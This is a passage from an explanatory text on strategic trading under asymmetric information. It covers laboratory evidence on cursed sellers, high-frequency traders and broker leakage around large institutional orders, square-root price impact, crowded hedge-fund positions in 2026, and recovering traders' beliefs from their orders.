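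If costs are correlated, a high price suggests that the rivals' estimates are high and therefore that the seller's own cost is probably high too. A seller who realises this offers fewer extra units as the price rises. When all three do so, each has more power to move the price. With three sellers, equilibrium multiplies that power, relative to the version with independent costs, by

(1 + M)/(1 − M), where M = 3ρφ/((1 − ρ)(1 + 2ρ + φ))

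Here ρ is the correlation, and φ, which was 0.36, is the variance of the error in the estimates divided by the variance of costs. M is then 0.63, so power over the price should be about 4.4 times as high.

In the experiment by Bayona and colleagues, students acting as sellers behaved much as the equilibrium predicts when costs were independent, and their behaviour was not measurably different when costs were correlated. Fully cursed sellers would also behave the same way in both cases, because they ignore what the price reveals. Of the four predictions tested, theirs was the only one that could not be rejected for average behaviour.

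Individual students are harder to classify. Bayona and colleagues estimate that 91 per cent followed the equilibrium when costs were independent, but only 5 per cent did when costs were correlated. Most of the others look either cursed (46 per cent) or like price-takers (48 per cent), who learn from the price but ignore their own effect on it. On the scale above, cursed sellers have a power of 1 and price-takers 0.82, so the two are barely distinguishable in the data. The scarcity of equilibrium sellers is much more certain, since their power would be 4.4.

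In a further session, 24 students also received the expected costs of all three sellers given their own estimate. Their results were similar, so the difficulty was probably not the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. In two other versions, with much less precise estimates, correlation did raise the sellers' power significantly, though by far less than in equilibrium. Full cursedness predicts no rise, so some students must have learned something from the price, perhaps because their own estimates were so imprecise.

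It may also matter when traders see the price. Bayona and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Ngangoué and Weizsäcker found that traders responded sensibly to a price they had already seen, but had trouble when they had to submit orders in advance and work out what each possible price would mean.

### Hidden insiders

*Call and Continuous Trading Mechanisms under Asymmetric Information* (Charles Schnitzlein, 1996) reports an experiment in which several people played different roles in a market like Kyle's. It compared continuous trading with a call auction, which collects orders and executes them together at one price. Noise traders lost significantly less to informed traders in the call auction, and prices were not significantly less accurate. How much traders lose to better-informed rivals therefore depends on the trading rules as well as on what the rivals know.

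Schnitzlein (2002), in *Price Formation and Market Quality When the Number and Presence of Insiders Is Unknown*, dropped the usual assumption that everyone knows how many insiders there are. When he announced the number before trading, the outcomes broadly matched the theory. When he did not, the insiders varied the size and timing of their trades to hide from the dealers and from one another. The dealers struggled to identify insiders' trades, and liquidity did not depend on the number of insiders. In Kyle's model, by contrast, each order moves the price less when there are more insiders, but only because the market makers know the number.

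### From students to trading firms

Firms have more money at stake than these students, who earned on average £16.50 in London and €22 in Valencia for about two and a half hours. Firms also employ specialists and trade for years, which should help them learn from losses, although market prices are noisy and noise slowed the students' learning. The students' inexperience may matter less than it seems. Bayona and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which Guillaume Fréchette found that professionals and students behave alike in most respects in economic experiments.

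Students in these experiments know the odds, so when one trades at a loss, different priors cannot be the reason. This also limits what the experiments can show, because firms don't know the odds, and a student who reasons well when given them might not do so otherwise.

A larger difference is that the private information in most of these experiments concerns the value of an asset, whereas in the position-building game it concerns the firms' targets. Saran (2018) is closer to the position-building game, because two people bargain over a good that may be worth a different amount to each. He varied the mix of rival types by adding computer players that always bid or asked exactly their own valuation. The students mostly bid strategically, but they were no more strategic when they might face these naive players.

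In the two-period trading game, cursed firms would buy the same quantities as firms that reason correctly, because only the averages of a rival's target and first purchase affect a firm's expected cost. In the hidden-target example, firm 1 buys 58.3 shares first even if it doesn't realise that the 108.3-share purchases come from the type that wants 200. The mistake matters when firms can change their orders as prices move. In the longer version of that example, firm 1 should raise the probability of a large rival from 50 to 70 per cent after seeing others buy 80 shares, but a firm that makes the students' mistake would leave it at 50.

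## Evidence from real markets

Researchers don't assign traders' private information in real markets, as they do in the laboratory, so they have to infer it from orders and prices. The best data also record which account placed each order, so researchers can check whether large orders overlap, whether rivals detect them and how far they move the price.

Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) identified 30,092 institutional orders in Finnish stocks in 2007. During an average order, other institutions' orders in the same direction made up 8.2 per cent of the market's volume, and those in the opposite direction made up 17.3 per cent. Large orders therefore overlap and institutions compete for the same shares, but about twice as much of the other institutional trading is on the opposite side. The position-building game represents those counterparties only through its price rule.

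### How long a large order stays hidden

High-frequency traders are firms that trade all day with fast computers and usually hold little stock overnight. Like the arbitrageur in the model of Moallemi and colleagues, they have no target of their own. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) examines how ten of them traded around 5,136 orders that four institutions placed in 30 Swedish stocks between January 2011 and March 2013. The orders averaged $2.2 million, or 3.9 per cent of a stock's daily volume, and took just over four hours. The exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade at the end of the day, so van Kervel and Menkveld knew which trades came from high-frequency traders.

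In the first hours of an institution's buy order, the high-frequency traders together built a short position of about $20,000. They had bought that back by the seventh hour, and after about 20 hours they held roughly $300,000 of the stock while the institution was still buying. Few orders lasted long enough for this to happen. The high-frequency traders' later buying was statistically significant for about a sixth of the buy orders, and their later selling for about a tenth of the sell orders.

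Institutions and high-frequency traders might simply be reacting to the same market conditions. To check this, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each institutional order with a period in the same stock that had similar volume, returns and volatility, but when none of the four institutions traded. In the periods matched to buy orders, the high-frequency traders sold throughout and never switched to buying.

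This delay fits a rival that has to learn about the order from trades, since a predatory trader that already knew about it would trade ahead from the start. The high-frequency traders also seem to have learned why the institution was trading, because they built large positions only alongside the orders followed by the largest lasting price changes. When their same-direction trading was one standard deviation higher, the lasting price change was 15 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) instead of 6.

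The same increase was associated with about $4,500 of extra implementation cost, roughly doubling the average of $4,294, and about $850 of extra profit for the high-frequency traders. The seller also loses more than the arbitrageur gains in the equilibria computed by Moallemi and colleagues. Van Kervel and Menkveld make no causal claim, and part of the Swedish association may reflect reverse causation, because an order that moves the price a lot is easier to detect.

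On average, the institutions traded at a constant rate. In the third of orders that high-frequency traders followed most strongly, the institution's trading rate fell by 54 per cent after those traders switched from trading against the order to trading with it. Van Kervel and Menkveld take this as a sign that institutions can tell when rivals have detected them, but an institution might also slow down because its order is nearly complete.

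#### A fee that slowed fast traders

A change in Canadian rules gives better evidence on cause. On 1 April 2012 the market regulator began charging traders according to the number of messages they sent, and high-frequency traders' messages fell by about 20 per cent. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) compares trading costs before and after the change, using about 1.2 million institutional trades from January 2012 to June 2013. The price impact of large trades fell by about 15 per cent, but the fixed cost of a trade rose by about three basis points because high-frequency traders widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Trades above roughly $2 million became cheaper and smaller ones more expensive.

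Price impact fell by about 28 per cent for the institutions whose past trades had been most profitable and by much less for the others, as one would expect if fast traders raise costs mainly by detecting informed orders. However, the data cover only three months before the fee for comparison.

Korajczyk and Murphy also found that public information about past returns and imbalances between buying and selling helped predict when a large institutional trade was under way. High-frequency traders' positions moved in the direction of these predictions. The traders also reduced unwanted positions faster during such trades, cutting a moderate position by 32.4 per cent in 15 minutes, compared with 21.6 per cent at other times. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute this difference to what the traders inferred from the institution's orders.

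### When a broker knows the target

A rival can also learn about an order from someone who handles it. Brokers see their clients' trades every day and can often tell that a fund will keep selling. Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, using US trade records from 1999 to 2014. They found about 400 fire sales, in which a fund sold far more than usual for at least five trading days in a row. Each fire sale involved 20 stocks on average. The selling funds used an average of 29 brokers each, and the researchers treated a broker as aware of the sale only if it handled a large share of the fund's trades.

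Other clients of the aware brokers were more likely to sell the same stocks alongside the fund than to buy from it. This was most common among the brokers' best clients, who earned about 25 basis points over ten days. The fund's trades had about 40 per cent more price impact when they went through aware brokers. Within ten days, other managers bought back between 30 and 42 per cent of the positions they had sold during a fire sale, which suggests that many of them had no lasting doubts about the stock.

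Nobody observed a broker passing on information, and the main alternative explanation is that the fund and the other clients reacted to the same bad news. Barbon and colleagues got similar results when they left out sales around earnings announcements, analysts' changes of opinion and negative press reports. They also studied 27 fund families from which investors withdrew money after a 2003 scandal over illegal late trading. Those funds had to sell for reasons unrelated to the stocks, and clients of their brokers again sold the same stocks on the same days.

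In Harsanyi's terms, these clients and the rest of the market are different types because they know different things about the selling fund. If the fund underestimates the probability of facing an informed rival, it will also underestimate the cost of selling slowly.

### When everyone knows the target

Some funds announce their trades in advance. The United States Oil Fund tracks the price of crude oil by holding futures, which are contracts to buy oil in a later month. Every month it must sell the contracts that are about to expire and buy those for the following month. It publishes the dates, and anyone can estimate the quantities from its published size. *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) studies the 12 monthly switches between March 2008 and February 2009, when the fund's sales grew from 1 to 16 per cent of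 the day's volume in the expiring contract.

Whether rivals help or harm such a fund depends on how long price impact lasts and how many rivals there are. Bessembinder and colleagues model three periods, with the fund selling only in the second. The table shows how far the price the fund receives falls if the fund sells 12,000 contracts and each 1,000 sold lowers the price by 1 cent.

| | Impact gone by the next period | Impact permanent |
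|---|---|---|
| No rival | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| One rival | 8 cents | 16 cents |
| Many competing rivals | 4 cents | 12 cents |

If price impact fades at once, a single rival does best by selling 2,000 contracts before the fund sells, buying 4,000 from the fund, and selling 2,000 afterwards. Its early sales no longer affect the price when the fund sells, and its purchases support that price. If price impact is permanent, the rival sells 8,000 contracts first, then buys back half while the fund is selling and half afterwards. Its early sales lower the price at which the fund sells.

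On the fund's trading days, only 1.4 per cent of the temporary price impact in the expiring contract remained after one minute. In the next month's contract, 69 per cent remained after one minute and 33 per cent after three, so a rival would have had to trade within minutes of the fund to harm it. Part of the impact of ordinary oil trades was permanent, but the fund's trades should reveal nothing new about oil, because everyone knows why it is trading.

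The market absorbed the fund's trades well. Compared with days shortly before each switch, the bid-ask spread in the expiring contract narrowed slightly, from 1.17 to 1.13 basis points. The number of accounts supplying liquidity in the next month's contract rose from 860 to 1,416. Account records show that some traders sold the expiring contract ahead of the fund, but they bought from it on the day of the switch. Bessembinder and colleagues found no increase in selling alongside the fund.

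The fund still paid about 25 basis points for each switch, or 3 per cent a year, according to daily prices from 2006 to 2013. The price gap between the two contracts began to widen before the fund traded, which suggests that some traders moved ahead of it. The widening disappeared in the last five days before expiry.

The fire sales turned out differently, although those funds also sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. One possible reason is that only a few clients knew about a fire sale, while anyone could know about the oil fund's trades. In the model of Bessembinder and colleagues, the selling fund gets a better price when more rivals compete. Another possible reason is that stocks sold in a fire sale recover more slowly than the expiring oil contract, where an order's temporary impact faded within minutes. Comparing the two studies can't show which difference matters more.

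### What firms can know about price impact

The trading models assume that price impact grows in proportion to the number of shares traded. Market data contradict this for large orders. Researchers usually fit the formula

price change = c × σ × (Q/V)^δ

where Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's daily volume, σ is its typical daily price movement and c is a constant. Proportional impact would mean δ = 1.

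Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The exponent δ averaged 0.489 across 2,299 stock samples, so impact grows roughly with the square root of order size. With their average coefficient c of 0.84 and a daily price movement of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of daily volume moves the price by 0.17 per cent. An order four times as large moves it by 0.34 per cent, compared with 0.67 per cent under a proportional rule.

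The estimates of δ had a standard deviation of 0.071 across stocks. When Sato and Kanazawa simulated markets in which δ was exactly one half, the standard deviation was 0.062, so most of the variation is probably sampling error. Estimates from other markets are similar. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated δ at 0.50 for Apple shares, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.32 to 0.66. *Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (2025) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for futures on bonds, share indices and corn.

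#### One firm's view

A single firm has much less data than the Tokyo exchange. Sato and Kanazawa also estimated δ for each of 1,293 active traders with at least 10,000 orders. The average was again close to one half, but the standard deviation was 0.177, and most of that was sampling error too. A firm with thousands of orders could therefore easily estimate δ at 0.35 or 0.65. In the futures study, the traders' own orders were too few to estimate impact reliably for each product. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tested estimates of δ on simulated samples of 500 and 5,000 orders and found them very noisy and usually too high. A firm that relied on such an estimate would think impact is closer to proportional than it is.

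Public trade records offer far more data, but they don't show which trades belong to the same order. Vasaikar grouped runs of mostly buying or mostly selling into presumed orders. Such a run can include several firms' trades, which makes one firm's impact look about twice as large as it is. Vasaikar estimates c at 0.69 before correcting for this and 0.34 after. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) shows through simulations that reconstructed orders can recover the shape of the law well, except for small orders, where impact looks more nearly proportional to order size than it is.

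Firms in the position-building game also need to know κ, the ratio of permanent to temporary impact, which may differ even between similar assets. Bessembinder and colleagues estimate that permanent impact is about 2.1 times temporary impact for purchases of the expiring oil contract, but only 1.2 times for purchases of the next month's. Their definitions differ from Chriss's, so these ratios are not values of κ, but they suggest that a firm can't use one contract's estimate for another.

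Researchers also disagree about why orders move prices. In Kyle's model, market makers raise the price because a buyer may know something. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo data to argue that the cause is mechanical. In that data, the price impact of even single trades follows a square-root law and fades with the square root of time. The Swedish orders suggest that information also plays a role, because about two thirds of their average price impact remained a day later, and more remained when high-frequency traders had followed the order.

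#### What a square-root rule would change

In the hidden-target example, only the average of the rival's possible targets matters to firm 1. If price impact instead depends on the square root of the two firms' combined purchases, firm 1 needs the whole probability distribution of those targets. Suppose firm 1 buys 100 shares. If it knows the rival wants 100, the impact is √200 = 14.1. If the rival is equally likely to want 0 or 200, the average impact is (√100 + √300)/2 = 13.7, which is only 3 per cent lower. The exact equilibria in the position-building literature don't cover this case.

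### Crowded positions

A position is crowded when many funds hold it. Each fund knows its own holding but can only estimate how many others share it and how soon they would sell. In October 2026 many hedge funds sold shares in AI-related companies at the same time. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), on the trade site HedgeCo.Net, reports figures from Goldman Sachs, a broker to hedge funds. Funds that buy some stocks and bet against others lost money on every trading day of the week to 15 October. Hedge funds were net sellers of a basket of about 100 AI-related stocks for five sessions in a row. Goldman said most of the selling came from funds closing existing positions.

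Between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, there was no day on which three common types of equity fund each lost more than 0.8 per cent. There were three such days in 2026. According to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* (2026), hedge funds lost more than 3 per cent in the week ending 20 November.

These figures fit a game in which funds underestimated how many rivals held the same stocks, but they also fit the simpler explanation that bad news hit all the funds at once. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) lists crowded technology positions, geopolitical shocks and credit market volatility among the causes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need each fund's orders and a comparison like the matched periods in the Swedish study.

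The position-building models also assume that each firm has a fixed target, which may matter in a sell-off. A fund that trades with borrowed money may have to sell more after a loss, so its rivals' sales can change its target as well as the price it gets.

### Working back from orders to beliefs

None of these data include the firms' beliefs. Economists who study auctions often recover hidden information by assuming that the bidders are in a Bayesian equilibrium. Consider a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If G(b) is the probability that a bid of b wins, a bidder who values the item at v expects a profit of (v − b) × G(b). Setting the derivative to zero gives

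v = b + G(b)/g(b)

where g(b) is the rate at which the probability of winning rises with the bid. Researchers can't see v, but they can estimate G and g from past bids and then calculate it. Suppose there is one rival, whose bids have been spread evenly between 0 and 50. Then G(b)/g(b) = b, so a bidder who offers 30 must value the item at 60.

This works only if the bidder's beliefs match the record of past bids. A bidder who wrongly thinks the rival never bids below 20 would offer 30 for an item it values at 40. The researcher would still calculate a value of 60 and could not detect the mistake from that one bid.

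In trading, the researcher may see a firm's whole order and so learn its target, but the firm's beliefs about its rivals remain hidden. Suppose that in the two-period game a firm buys 58.3 of its 100 shares first. This would be its best response to any of these beliefs:

- One rival wants 100 shares and will buy 58.3 of them first.
- One rival wants 200 shares and will buy 133.3 of them first.
- There is no strategic rival, but a non-strategic trader will buy 66.7 shares at a constant rate.

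The firm may also have no beliefs about its rivals. If 58.3 per cent of the market's usual volume comes in the first period, a firm that tracks the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) buys 58.3 per cent of its order then, just as it would in the equilibrium. van Kervel and Menkveld found that the institutions in their sample often seem to have traded this way. A Bayesian equilibrium can therefore fit a firm's orders exactly even if the firm never considered its rivals' types.

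To tell whether a firm trades strategically or follows a rule, researchers would need an event that changes only what the firm knows about its rivals. If it became common knowledge that the rival wanted 300 shares instead of 100, a strategic firm would raise its first purchase from 58.3 to 91.7 shares, while a firm following VWAP would still buy 58.3. The Canadian fee came from outside the market, as such a test requires, but it changed what fast traders paid to send messages, not what institutions knew about those traders.
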